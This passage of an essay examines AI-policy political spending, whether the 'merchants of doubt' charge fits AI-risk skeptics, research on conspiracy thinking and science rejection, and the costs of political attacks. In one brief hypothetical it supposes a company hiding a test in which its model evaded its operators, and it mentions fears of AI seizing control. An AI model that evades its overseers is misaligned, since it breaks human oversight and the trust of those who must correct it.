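The largest spender supporting light regulation is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to federal filings, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife are also among the biggest donors. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. The network wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws.

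AI money also supports the other side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a rival network, Public First, which favors tighter regulation. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written a New York law on AI. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million for him.

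This makes some of the larger totals misleading as evidence for the tobacco comparison. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The center campaigns against big money in politics, so it has reason to count Anthropic's donations with the rest. But a critic can't cite the whole sum as spending to deny AI risk, because some of the donors wanted Congress to take the risk more seriously.

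Innovation Council Action launched in March 2026 with a pledge to spend $100 million on the midterms, but Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, reports that the money never appeared and that the group's political committee dissolved without raising or spending anything. According to a Utah filing, two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft says that it is not a donor and that its employees may serve on boards in their personal capacity.

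Innovation Council Action does have a social media operation, which regularly posts videos of Sacks, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and other people who oppose regulation. Hashim adds that the Midas Project, the watchdog Johnston belongs to, has gathered evidence suggesting that paid influencers spread some of these videos. If that is right, it is closer to what the tobacco companies did than any campaign donation is, because viewers would mistake a paid message for an independent opinion. ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow raises the same question about people who warn about AI risk.

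This spending shows that parts of the industry pay to influence AI policy, but not that they pay for doubt about the danger. A donor who wants one national law instead of fifty state laws may think extinction is absurd, or may think it possible but believe that state laws would do nothing to prevent it. To tell the difference, one would have to look at what the groups claim about AI itself in their advertisements and videos. Tobacco companies also donated to politicians, but Oreskes and Conway built their case on payments for research and publicity that disputed the science.

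### What the companies admit

Cigarette makers publicly denied that smoking caused cancer while privately accepting that it did, whereas leaders of several AI companies have warned publicly about the dangers of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects some of their statements. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman has described superintelligence as probably the greatest danger to humanity's survival, and Elon Musk considers AI a fundamental risk to civilization. Amodei and Altman also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

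Most of the public paid little attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic after Coxon's resignation, when millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, sometimes at 10 or 20%. The companies had not hidden this from them.

A warner could fairly reply that it is easy for companies to admit a distant danger in general terms, and that what matters is whether they are honest about the systems they sell now. A company could say that superintelligence might kill everyone and still conceal a test in which its current model evaded its operators. That would resemble the tobacco case quite closely, since the cigarette makers hid what they knew about their own product. A company's statements about extinction don't show whether it is concealing such a test, so somebody would have to compare its internal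 test results with what it published.

OpenAI's chief executive has warned of extinction, while its president has funded opposition to strict regulation. This could be hypocrisy, a disagreement between the two executives, or a shared belief that the danger is real but the proposed laws are bad. Andreessen and Sacks are simpler cases. Both have financial interests in AI, but they have openly and consistently rejected such warnings, and no known document shows either of them privately taking them seriously.

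### Skeptics with no industry to serve

The label fits some skeptics very badly. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru regard talk of extinction as a distraction, but they also want AI companies under much tighter control. They are among the industry's harshest critics, so it is hard to see why the industry would sponsor them. Gebru's time at Google ended in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she wrote with Bender and others on the dangers of large language models.

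Many other skeptics are academics, and Field found academics about as doubtful as people in industry. Companies benefit from some of the skeptics' arguments, but that doesn't mean they paid for them, and Baum himself expected companies to find plenty of honest skeptics to quote. If a lobbyist quotes LeCun, that doesn't mean LeCun shares the lobbyist's motives. His years at Meta are a reason to check his arguments more carefully, but they aren't evidence that Meta told him what to think.

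AI skeptics also include no obvious equivalent of Seitz or Singer. The link to earlier industries is through political methods rather than scientific experts. Campaign Legal Center points out that the AI donors are following the model of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to resist regulation. That is a reason to watch the donors, but it is little reason to distrust a computer scientist who doubts that language models could take over the world.

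Skeptics can also object that the frame treats an open question as a closed one. Doctors could count the smokers who died, but nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters. When the evidence is this uncertain, reasonable people can be expected to disagree without being paid to. Warners who treat every disagreement as manufactured also lose the chance to learn that they are wrong.

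A loose version of the frame, in which any tie to an AI company disqualifies a person, would hurt the warners' own case. It would exclude most people who know how the best systems work, including Hubinger, Coxon and the 1,100 employees who signed the letter on slowing development. A warner who trusts Anthropic researchers when they are afraid but dismisses them as compromised when they are calm is judging their credibility by their conclusions. And if companies gain from fear, as some critics charge, it isn't clear whether an industry mouthpiece would be paid to play the risks up or down.

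Warners can fairly answer the complaint about consensus by pointing out that scientists had not fully agreed about the dangers of smoking in 1953 either. The companies' campaign then helped delay the public's acceptance of those dangers. If an AI catastrophe would come before any consensus, waiting for agreement would always favor the companies. But this argument is about how much proof governments should require before they act. It works just as well if every skeptic is sincere, because a 5% chance of extinction could justify strict laws by itself.

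### Which skeptics the frame could fit

The full "merchants of doubt" charge doesn't fit any prominent AI skeptic on present evidence. Experts have not settled the size of the risk, and nobody has shown that a company privately accepts the danger while paying others to deny it. A weaker charge, that people with money in AI pay for messages that serve their interests, fits the largest donors to both Leading the Future and Public First. Innovation Council Action deserves the closest look because influencers were reportedly paid to spread its videos, but the videos could turn out to be mainly about regulation.

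This would change if someone found a contract under which a company or political group paid a scientist to dispute the risk, especially if the scientist didn't disclose the payment. It would also change if someone found a memo in which an executive who publicly calls the danger a fantasy tells colleagues that it is real, or instructions for influencers to say that experts see no danger. Safety tests that a company hid while assuring customers that its systems were under control would also count, whatever its executives had said about superintelligence.

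The lack of such documents so far is only mild evidence that they don't exist, since the tobacco companies kept theirs private for decades, until lawsuits forced their release. But similar documents from an AI company would have a more limited effect on the question of risk. When people learned to ignore the tobacco companies' scientists, they were left with thousands of studies showing that cigarettes kill. If they learned to ignore every paid skeptic of AI risk, they would still be left with the unpaid skeptics, and with researchers whose estimates of the risk range from near zero to more than 50%.

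## Conspiracy thinking and the rejection of warnings

A listener who dismisses the radio scientist because of her donors still has to deal with people who give the same warning and have no such donors. He can dismiss them all at once if he thinks they are secretly working together. Psychologists have studied whether some people are generally inclined to think this way, and whether that inclination leads them to reject scientific warnings. Most of their research concerns climate change, where they have found a weak link between the two in the United States and little sign of one in most other countries.

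### How conspiracist ideation differs from suspicion

*NASA Faked the Moon Landing—Therefore, (Climate) Science Is a Hoax* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Gignac, 2013) defines conspiracist ideation as the attempt to explain an important political or social event as a secret plot by powerful people or organizations. Under this definition, the plot can be real. Historians who describe the tobacco companies' campaign also explain events by a secret plot, and they can prove it with memos. One of the tobacco industry's internal documents offered a conspiracy theory too, describing medical researchers as an "oligopolistic cartel" that manufactured evidence against smoking.

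The historians differ from the industry in how they treat evidence. Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer (2013), in *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science*, describe several habits of thought that mark conspiracist ideation. The table contrasts them with ordinary suspicion of a particular person or organization.

| | Suspicion of a named actor | Conspiracist ideation |
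|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the plot | Weakens the suspicion | Becomes part of the plot |
| Who is involved | People with a known link to the deed | Anyone who contradicts the theory |
| Odd details | Count alongside everything else | Count for more than everything else |
| Incompatible versions of the plot | At most one can be true | Several seem true at once |
| Unrelated events | Need their own evidence | Look like plots too |

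Suppose the listener suspects that a foundation told the scientist to exaggerate, then reads their letters and finds that the foundation asked her to be more cautious. If he becomes less sure of his idea, he was only suspicious. If he decides that the foundation wrote the letters to cover its tracks, and that the journalist who published them must be helping, he is showing the first two marks of conspiracy thinking. He would presumably also have taken a letter asking for more alarm as proof, and the letters can't be evidence for a plot if he would take them as proof whatever they said.

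The list of plotters grows because believers have to explain each new witness. Skeptical Science, a website that defends climate research, points out that when inquiries cleared climate scientists of fraud, people who believed in a climate hoax had to add the investigators and their governments to the plot. But a larger plot is harder to keep secret. If all 1,100 AI company employees who signed the letter on slowing development were part of a scheme, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody would expose it is about 33% (0.999¹¹⁰⁰). If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be about 1 in 60,000.

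### Two surveys about climate science

Lewandowsky and colleagues first surveyed readers of climate blogs in 2010. Eight blogs that supported climate science posted a link to the questionnaire. The researchers also approached five skeptical blogs, but none posted the link. The survey received 1,377 responses, and the researchers kept 1,145 after removing incomplete responses, those with implausible ages, and multiple responses from the same IP address.

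Respondents said how much they agreed with statements about climate science, free markets and twelve conspiracy theories, including that NASA staged the moon landings and that British royals had Princess Diana killed. They also said whether HIV causes AIDS and smoking causes lung cancer. The researchers asked about two other theories, a climate hoax and a government plot to create AIDS, but left them out of the conspiracy score because people might adopt them only to justify rejecting the science.

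The second survey, in June 2012, used a paid panel of 1,001 Americans chosen to resemble the population. It covered six conspiracy theories, climate science, vaccines and genetically modified food. The table shows how strongly two predictors were related to acceptance of the science in each survey. A weight of −0.21 means a person one standard deviation higher in conspiracist ideation would accept the science 0.21 standard deviations less, if the other predictors were equal. The panel figures come from *Correction* (Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer, 2015), which fixed some small errors, including two participants' wrongly recorded ages.

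| Survey and subject | Conspiracist ideation | Support for free markets |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs: climate science | −0.21 | −0.77 |
| Blogs: HIV and smoking | −0.55 | −0.49 |
| Panel: climate science | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Panel: vaccines | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Panel: modified food | −0.13 | No reliable link |

Conspiracist ideation mattered a good deal for vaccines and medicine, but for climate science it mattered much less than political views did. The weight of −0.20 also overstates the link in the panel, where the unadjusted correlation between conspiracist ideation and acceptance of climate science was only −0.09. The adjusted figure is larger because the model in effect compares people with similar politics. Conservatives and supporters of free markets were the most likely to reject climate science but slightly less likely than others to hold conspiracy beliefs, which weakened the unadjusted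 correlation.

A correlation of −0.09 is almost useless for judging individuals. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 53% of the more conspiracy-minded half of the population would be in the half less accepting of climate science, compared with 47% of the less conspiracy-minded half.

### The critics and the reply

Dixon and Jones (2015), in *Conspiracist ideation as a predictor of climate-science rejection*, reanalyzed both surveys and concluded that the data did not support even this link. Lewandowsky and colleagues had assumed that acceptance of climate science falls in a straight line as conspiracist ideation rises. Dixon and Jones instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that it was not a straight line.

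The panel's average scores help explain their objection. On a scale where 3 means "neutral", the average was 2.37 for the conspiracy theories and 3.24 for climate science. Somebody who answers "neutral" to everything therefore scores above average on conspiracist ideation and below average on climate science. Enough people like that could produce a negative correlation even if none of them believed a conspiracy theory. A comment below Climate Audit's *Jones and Dixon Refute Conspiracy Theorist Lewandowsky* (2015), apparently written by Dixon and Jones, says the surveys show only that people who are undecided about conspiracy theories are also undecided about the climate. A reviewer had asked them to cut that conclusion from their paper.

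They also objected that the blog survey had reached few skeptics. Another commenter on the blog, which is critical of climate research, calculated that on average only 177 of the 1,145 respondents (about 15%) disagreed with a given statement about the climate. The researchers used this sample to explain why people reject climate science.

Lewandowsky replied in *The robust relationship between conspiracist cognition and rejection of (climate) science*, on Shaping Tomorrow's World. He agreed that the blog sample was lopsided, but said this did not affect the statistical technique he and his colleagues had used. He also said that Dixon and Jones had used a cruder method that ignores measurement error, which shrank the association to a third of its size. Dixon and Jones had removed 35 people who answered "neutral" throughout from the panel data. This made the simple correlation statistically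 insignificant, but made no difference to the original model. Lewandowsky warned that dropping participants after looking at the data is a potentially questionable research practice that researchers should use only with great care.

That is a good general rule, but Dixon and Jones removed those 35 people to test whether undecided respondents had produced the correlation. Lewandowsky also objected that they had no theoretical reason to predict conspiracy beliefs from climate views instead of the reverse, a switch that made the association disappear. But a straight-line correlation is equally strong in both directions. If the result depends on the direction, the relationship is probably curved, as Dixon and Jones had argued.

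Both sides agreed that the association is small. Lewandowsky estimated that it accounts for about 4% of the variation in acceptance of climate science, compared with more than 60% for free-market views. The 4% figure is about right for the blog survey, but the panel's unadjusted correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

### "Recursive Fury"

The argument over these surveys produced much source derogation. Climate Audit called Lewandowsky a conspiracy theorist in a headline, and one commenter thought he and his colleagues had probably falsified their data. Meanwhile, Lewandowsky and other researchers had collected blog comments about the moon-landing paper and classified many as conspiracist, publishing the results in *Frontiers in Psychology* in 2013 as "Recursive Fury".

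The journal retracted the paper in 2014. According to the retraction notice, an investigation had found no academic or ethical problems, but the legal context was "insufficiently clear". The publisher later added that the paper had not sufficiently protected the rights of the people it discussed, whom readers could identify. MIT Technology Review's *Conspiracists Concur* reports that a new version, "Recurrent Fury", appeared in another journal.

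Some critics complained that the researchers would count any criticism of their work as conspiracist. The researchers replied on Skeptical Science that they had taken their criteria from earlier studies, and that the criteria had nothing to do with the merit of a criticism. This is a reasonable defense of the method, but it means a comment could meet the criteria and still be correct. For example, someone who wrongly suspected the researchers of a plot might have been right that they had surveyed few skeptics.

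### What changes from country to country

If conspiracy thinking by itself made people reject climate science, the two should be linked in every country where people think this way. In 2016, psychologists surveyed 5,323 people in 25 countries. They asked about the causes of climate change and about four conspiracy theories, concerning the deaths of John F. Kennedy and Princess Diana, the September 11 attacks and a secret world government. They also measured political views in four ways.

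All five measures correlated most strongly with climate skepticism in the United States, the only country where all five correlations were statistically significant. About three quarters of all the comparisons showed no significant relationship. The link between conspiracy beliefs and climate skepticism was also reliably stronger in the United States than the average for five other English-speaking countries, so poor translation of the questions can't explain the difference.

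The individual countries' results are less informative. About 160 people per country passed the attention check, so a correlation has to reach roughly 0.15 to be significant. A link as small as the one in the American panel would usually go undetected. The survey shows that the link is unusually strong in the United States, but it can't rule out a weaker link in other countries.

Politics is a plausible explanation. American politicians and think tanks have spent decades telling the public that climate science is a fraud, which gives people inclined to believe in plots a ready-made one. By comparison, in the 1970s and 1980s scientists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, and governments restricted them. Some companies and politicians disputed the science, but no popular movement did, although there were surely conspiracy-minded people then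 too. The chemicals were also much easier to replace than oil and coal, which may explain some of the difference.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Right-wing views were more closely related to climate skepticism in countries with high carbon emissions per person, where more people and companies have something to lose from climate policy. The pattern was similar for conspiracy beliefs, but it could have been due to chance. The survey also measured everything at once, so it can't show that political campaigns caused the link. If they did, conspiracy-minded Americans may become more likely to reject warnings about AI now that President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

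### A belief in one plot

A general tendency to believe conspiracy theories is different from a belief that one particular danger is a hoax. In the American panel, 200 of the 1,001 participants agreed that corrupt scientists had invented climate change to get research money. Answers to that question alone accounted for a third of the variation in acceptance of climate science, far more than that general tendency did.

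In *Climate of conspiracy*, Biddlestone, Azevedo and van der Linden (2022) pooled 22 samples with 20,765 participants. People who believed conspiracy theories about the climate were less likely to accept climate science, trust others, intend to help the environment or support climate policies, with moderate to large correlations. Biddlestone and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. For several outcomes, there were too few experiments to establish cause.

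The link between conspiracy belief and rejection of science is partly a matter of definition, because someone who thinks scientists invented global warming can hardly also think it is real. He may have believed the conspiracy theory first, or he may have disliked the science and adopted the theory to explain why so many scientists disagree with him. In the second case, the conspiracy theory is a form of source derogation applied to a whole profession.

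### Two predictions about AI

Conspiracist ideation could affect how people respond to warnings about AI in two opposite ways:

- They could reject the warnings as a plot, in which companies, donors or governments invent a danger to gain money or power.
- They could accept the warnings as proof of a plot, in which companies or governments know that AI is dangerous and are hiding it, or plan to use it against the public.

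Climate research offers a model for studying how conspiracy thinking relates to the rejection of warnings. De Gourville, Douglas and Sutton (2025), in *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs*, distinguish theories that scientists and politicians exaggerate climate change from theories that industry hides how bad it is. In four studies in the United States and Britain, both kinds of belief were related to belief in unrelated conspiracies. People who believed the exaggeration theories tended to deny climate change, while those who believed the industry theories tended to accept it. General conspiracy beliefs were not directly related to denial, and their indirect effects worked in opposite directions.

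Conspiracy thinking could lead some people to dismiss warnings about AI and others to believe them. If half of the conspiracy-minded people in a survey thought the danger was a hoax and the other half thought it was real but being covered up, the correlation between conspiracist ideation and belief in the danger might be zero, even though conspiracy thinking had influenced all of them. A researcher who reported only that correlation would miss the effect.

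The most closely related studies of AI lend some support to the second prediction, but none tests it directly. *Attitudes towards AI* measured "conspiracy mentality", a general readiness to believe conspiracy theories, and found that people with more of it viewed AI more negatively. But someone can dislike AI because it threatens their job or privacy and still think talk of extinction is absurd.

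*Suspicious of AI?* divides conspiracy theories about AI into those in which powerful people use AI for purposes such as tracking citizens and those in which AI itself may come to control humanity. In two experiments with 400 people each, participants believed such theories more when the researchers described AI as more autonomous, largely because it then seemed a greater threat to society. People who warn about AI risk often describe AI as increasingly autonomous, which might make some of their audience more suspicious of whoever is building it.

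The second type, the fear that AI will take control against its developers' wishes, is a strange thing to call a conspiracy theory, because it doesn't require anyone to plot anything. Hinton and Bengio warn of roughly this outcome. A questionnaire that counts this fear as a conspiracy belief will classify people who give such warnings as conspiracy theorists, even if they reject every other conspiracy theory. *Dark Future* introduces a questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs about AI, but because such a scale measures beliefs about AI, it can't show whether a general tendency to believe in plots comes first.

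Researchers could instead ask about conspiracy theories unrelated to technology, as in the climate surveys, and then ask separately whether people think someone is inventing the danger from AI or hiding it. They would need to repeat the survey in several countries to find out how much the answers depend on politics.

### "A scheme for control"

Sacks called Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic an orchestrated media operation, and in the two weeks after it, several writers suggested that fear of AI was a plot. In the headline of *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, Dragu (2026) asks whether the wave of alarm is real or "a scheme for control", and in the summary below it, whether the warnings are an excuse for global control. A question like this names no plotters and makes no claim, so no evidence could count against it.

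Strom (2026) argues in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* that the leading AI companies want to form a "too big to fail" cartel to avoid financial collapse. In exchange for rescuing them, he says, Democrats will get to decide what AI presents to the public as reality. He compares this to what he calls the COVID playbook and tells readers they can now recognize "the PsyOp" (psychological operation).

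Part of Strom's argument is ordinary suspicion. He names the people who would benefit and says how, and readers could check whether a proposed law would protect large companies from competitors. The alleged bargain between the companies and the Democrats is a bigger claim that would need evidence, such as a meeting, a message or a draft law that gives a party control over what chatbots say. His comparison with COVID adds no such evidence. It uses one supposed plot to support another, so it persuades only readers who already think the pandemic response was a manipulation.

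The clearest test would be how Strom responds to facts that don't fit his theory. OpenAI's president has helped fund a campaign against strict AI regulation, and Senator Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, wants to ban the product that the companies hope to build. Strom could answer that companies often hedge their bets and that Sanders doesn't speak for the party. That would be reasonable, and it would make the plot he alleges smaller. If he answered that the opposition was staged to make the scheme look real, he would be treating contrary evidence as part of the plot.

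Strom also thinks AI has real dangers, and the first on his list is "totalitarian information control". He rejects one warning about AI as a plot and gives another that centers on a plot, so one author can fit both predictions. This is a reason for researchers to ask about particular dangers instead of "AI risk" in general.

Critics of the companies have used similar language. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, writes of the "psyops" of a "chatbot industrial complex" and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built on the old myth of a hidden being inside the machine. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story the industry has imposed. "Imposed" could mean that executives planned it, or only that they talked about extinction so often that everyone else started to do so too.

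Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Her argument doesn't require a conspiracy, because the executives' wealth is public and their warnings could distract people whether or not anyone intends them to. She is suspicious of the executives' interests, and evidence could count against that suspicion, for example if politicians who worried about extinction also turned out to do more about present harms.

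### The claim that all skeptics are paid

The same tests should apply to someone who warns about AI risk and thinks that AI companies pay everyone who doubts the danger. Industry spending on AI politics is documented, so it can be reasonable to suspect a particular lobbyist or influencer. But a claim about all skeptics also has to cover opponents of the industry, such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru.

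A warner who learns of such skeptics could drop the word "all". He could instead say that the companies secretly tolerate the skeptics because they draw attention away from extinction, but then he is treating evidence against the plot as part of it. If he also adds the academics who agree with the skeptics and the journalists who quote those academics, his list of plotters grows in the same way as the list of people behind the supposed climate hoax.

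The missing payments are a harder case. After the tobacco companies' long secrecy, a warner can fairly say that a lack of documents doesn't prove a skeptic independent, and saying so doesn't make him a conspiracist. But he should be able to say where a payment would show up, such as in a grant disclosure or a lobbying record, and he should become less confident that the skeptic was paid if a search there finds nothing. If he becomes more confident because the companies must have hidden the payment well, he is reasoning as Strom would be if Strom called the opposition to regulation staged.

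## What attacks cost the attacker

A critic who calls the radio scientist a grifter may damage his own reputation as well as hers. Researchers call the harm to the attacker backlash, as in Roese and Sande's *Backlash effects in attack politics* (1993). Nearly all the evidence comes from election campaigns, where attackers become somewhat less popular but don't seem to lose many votes. Most people who argue about AI aren't running for office, so some of these results apply to them only loosely.

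### Why an attack can backfire

Attacks can damage the attacker's reputation partly because people dislike rudeness. Walter and Kutlaca, in *Tolerance of political intolerance*, write that politicians who behave aggressively violate moral norms about how people should treat each other, and that the public often disapproves. *The Montagu Principle* (2018), by the psychologists Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka, reports that uncivil remarks made a speaker seem less warm, and that this explained the damage to the speaker's reputation. The remarks had less effect on how honest or dominant the speaker seemed, so a listener could find a critic unpleasant and still believe him.

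An attack can also create sympathy for its target. During the 1993 Canadian election, the governing party ran advertisements with unflattering photographs of Jean Chrétien, whose face is partly paralyzed. Among 110 students surveyed before and after the ads, opinion of the attacker fell by about a third of a standard deviation and opinion of the target rose about as much, though other events in the campaign could have contributed. *Boost or Backlash*, a McGill University thesis that used a natural experiment, also found that attack ads reduced support for the parties that ran them and increased support for the parties they attacked.

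Listeners can attach a trait to a person who merely describes it in someone else, which psychologists call spontaneous trait transference. In a typical experiment, participants see a photograph of someone next to that person's remark about an acquaintance, for example that the acquaintance kept money he had collected for charity. Later, participants tend to think of the person in the photograph as dishonest, even when the remark gives them no logical reason to judge the speaker. Psychologists therefore think that participants are associating the face with a trait that came up at the same time.

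Carlston and Skowronski, in *Spontaneous Trait Transference to Familiar Communicators*, report that people attribute to a speaker the traits he describes in others, even when they already know him. The effect disappeared when other researchers used names instead of photographs. An investor who calls a scientist greedy on television may therefore seem greedier himself, but one who writes the same thing in a newsletter may not.

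Trait transference probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, praising others should help a speaker as reliably as criticizing them hurts. Koch and Obermaier found that people thought worse of politicians who described opponents negatively but didn't necessarily think better of those who praised others.

### How much attackers lose

Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007), in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, pooled 111 studies that compared negative advertisements or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that negative campaigning helped the attacker, and asterisks mark statistically significant results. The corrected figures give more weight to larger studies and adjust for unreliable measurement.

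| Outcome | Findings | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower opinion of the target | 31 | 0.29* | 0.14* |
| Opinion of the attacker | 40 | −0.37* | −0.21* |
| Opinion of the attacker relative to the target | 10 | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.14* | −0.04 |

In 33 of the 40 findings about attackers, people liked them less for attacking. The corrected average effect is small, at −0.21, which means that about 58% of the comparison group liked the attacker more than the average person who saw the attack did.

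Some researchers make the stronger claim that an attack hurts the attacker's reputation more than the target's. In Krebs's *Why Kindness Is a Winning Campaign Tactic*, Frimer calls this a "robust finding," and Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* also says that attackers lose more. Lau and colleagues' first and second rows seem to agree, but they come from different sets of studies. Only ten studies compared attacker and target directly, and one of them, in which 201 students rated ten advertisements, produced an enormous effect of −4.38. The other nine average about 0.18 in the attacker's favor, or almost exactly zero if larger studies count for more. Lau and colleagues concluded that the direct comparisons don't settle the question.

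Most of these studies also compared attacking with self-promotion, but a person can also stay silent. In one experiment with 374 likely voters during the 1988 presidential campaign, people who saw an attack ad from the candidate they liked less liked him more than people who saw no ad did. Somebody with nothing good to say about himself might therefore do better to attack than to stay silent, at least if few people know him.

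A candidate in a two-way race gains little from an attack that hurts him as much as it hurts his opponent. In the AI dispute, the attacker often has less to lose. A columnist who wants to discredit the radio scientist can accept being a little less liked if the scientist's warnings lose influence, and someone posting anonymously on X has almost no reputation to damage. A scientist who attacks a skeptic has more to lose, because she needs people to trust her the next time she explains a risk.

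### Do an attacker's own supporters approve?

Political commentators often say that politicians insult opponents to please their most loyal supporters. Frimer and Skitka tested this in four experiments with a total of 4,837 people and two observational studies covering the US Congress and Donald Trump. Krebs reports that they found Trump's daily approval ratings in his first year as president were lower, even among conservatives, when he had posted more insults on Twitter. But he may have posted more insults when bad news was already making him unpopular, so this doesn't show that the insults lowered his approval.

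The experiments are better evidence. In one, the researchers showed some participants several of Trump's rudest tweets and others civil ones, then asked how they felt about him. The rude tweets lowered approval among his opponents, undecided people and his ordinary supporters. Self-described diehard supporters didn't change their opinion, though Frimer warns that a sample can be too small to show an effect, so some of them may have been slightly pleased. But in an experiment on how Trump responded to a personal attack, even diehard supporters thought better of him when he replied politely. *The Montagu Principle* also reports that the insults did little to the reputations of the people he insulted.

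Supporters may mind less when the target is someone their whole group opposes. In one of the studies that Lau and colleagues included, 117 Democrats in Iowa in 2004 liked candidates slightly more when the candidates' advertisements attacked President George W. Bush, but the difference of 0.08 standard deviations could easily be chance. Survey experiments on disputes between governments found that verbal attacks made the other side less popular and caused little backlash against the attacker. An audience that regards effective altruists or AI executives as outsiders might be just as tolerant.

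Attackers also have reasons to continue even if most people disapprove. In Grossmann's *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?* (2025), the political scientist Mia Costa finds that divisive remarks still bring viral posts, television appearances and donations. Frimer adds that attacking the other side can show loyalty and help the attacker gain acceptance in a group. A podcast host who mocks "doomers" may care much more about his subscribers than about the average voter. The same may be true of someone who warns about AI risk and whose followers enjoy hearing that every skeptic is a shill.

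This attention may not last, or may come from only a few people. PsyPost's *Study suggests politicians’ incivility on social media tends to backfire* describes research by Matthew Feinberg and Frimer, who concluded that incivility makes people less interested in what a politician has to say. A rude post can still spread widely if a few enthusiasts share it.

### What raises or lowers the cost

The evidence is thin for the common assumption that criticizing someone's conduct is safer than criticizing his character. One study in the meta-analysis covered 97 US Senate elections and 6,110 survey respondents. Attacks on an opponent's positions lowered opinion of the opponent by 0.03 standard deviations, and attacks on character lowered it by 0.07. Both kinds lowered opinion of the attacker by between 0.01 and 0.05. These differences are tiny, and a political position isn't quite the same as conduct.

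Tone seems to matter more. In an experiment, 1,748 people rated how fair and informative a fictional candidate's advertisement was. The advertisement was either positive, critical but polite, or critical and rude. The polite criticism scored 0.14 standard deviations below the positive advertisement, and the rude criticism scored 0.51 below it. These ratings are of the advertisement, not the candidate, but they suggest that people can accept criticism while objecting to insults.

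Relevance probably matters too. Survey research on campaigns suggests that criticism hurts mainly the target when it is relevant and made in a legitimate way. Irrelevant, strident criticism tends to lower people's opinion of both the attacker and the target. A calm remark that the radio scientist's institute depends on donors who fear AI is relevant to her independence. A joke about her clothes isn't. Calling her a cultist probably falls in between, because it alleges that she ignores evidence, but usually without proof.

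Repeated attacks may hurt the attacker more than a single one. When 209 students watched ads from governors' races in other states, one attack ad reduced liking for its sponsor by 0.28 standard deviations and two reduced it by 0.74, compared with the same number of positive ads. In another experiment, 121 students liked a Senate candidate more after seeing one or two of his attacks, but less after a third.

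People also judge an attacker by whether he started the quarrel. PsyPost's *Study finds retaliatory incivility is judged less harshly than instigatory incivility* reports that people saw those who retaliated as more virtuous than those who struck first. In the workplace experiments, participants gave more status and rewards to an employee who was rude back to an instigator than to one who was rude to an uninvolved colleague. They judged retaliation more leniently but still didn't approve of it. In the AI dispute, attackers may find it hard to get this leniency, since each side can point to an earlier insult from the other.

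None of these patterns is firmly established. Lau and colleagues tested whether eight features of the studies, such as the number of advertisements, the medium and whether the candidates were real, explained why results varied, and found no consistent effect. They also found no sign that attacks work better for challengers than for incumbents. Most of the eight features describe how researchers ran a study, so fair criticism and crude insults could still have different effects.

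### Letting somebody else attack

Candidates can avoid some of the backlash by leaving the attack to a group. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence?*, ran three experiments in which participants saw the same negative advertisement but read that a candidate, a party or an independent group had sponsored it. The candidate benefited when a party attacked the opponent, and benefited more when a group did. The most likely reason is that many voters don't connect a group's advertisement with the candidate it helps. In 2012, Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov also found less backlash against a candidate when an unknown group made the attack.

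Naming the donors can reduce this advantage. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), an earlier experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, participants supported the attacked candidate more after learning who had paid for a group's attack ad. They may have discounted the attack once they knew about the donors' financial interests.

The groups that spend money on AI politics often have names that reveal little about their donors, so a company executive or a worried philanthropist could fund a harsh advertisement and lose little goodwill. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the Leading the Future network, which opposes strict regulation, operates through groups called Think Big, American Mission and Building the Future, while the other side has groups called Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

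A proxy protects its sponsor only while people don't know about the connection. If reporters reveal that an AI company secretly paid for insults, the company may be blamed for both the insults and the secrecy. None of these experiments tested the effect of such a later exposure.

### Scientists who attack

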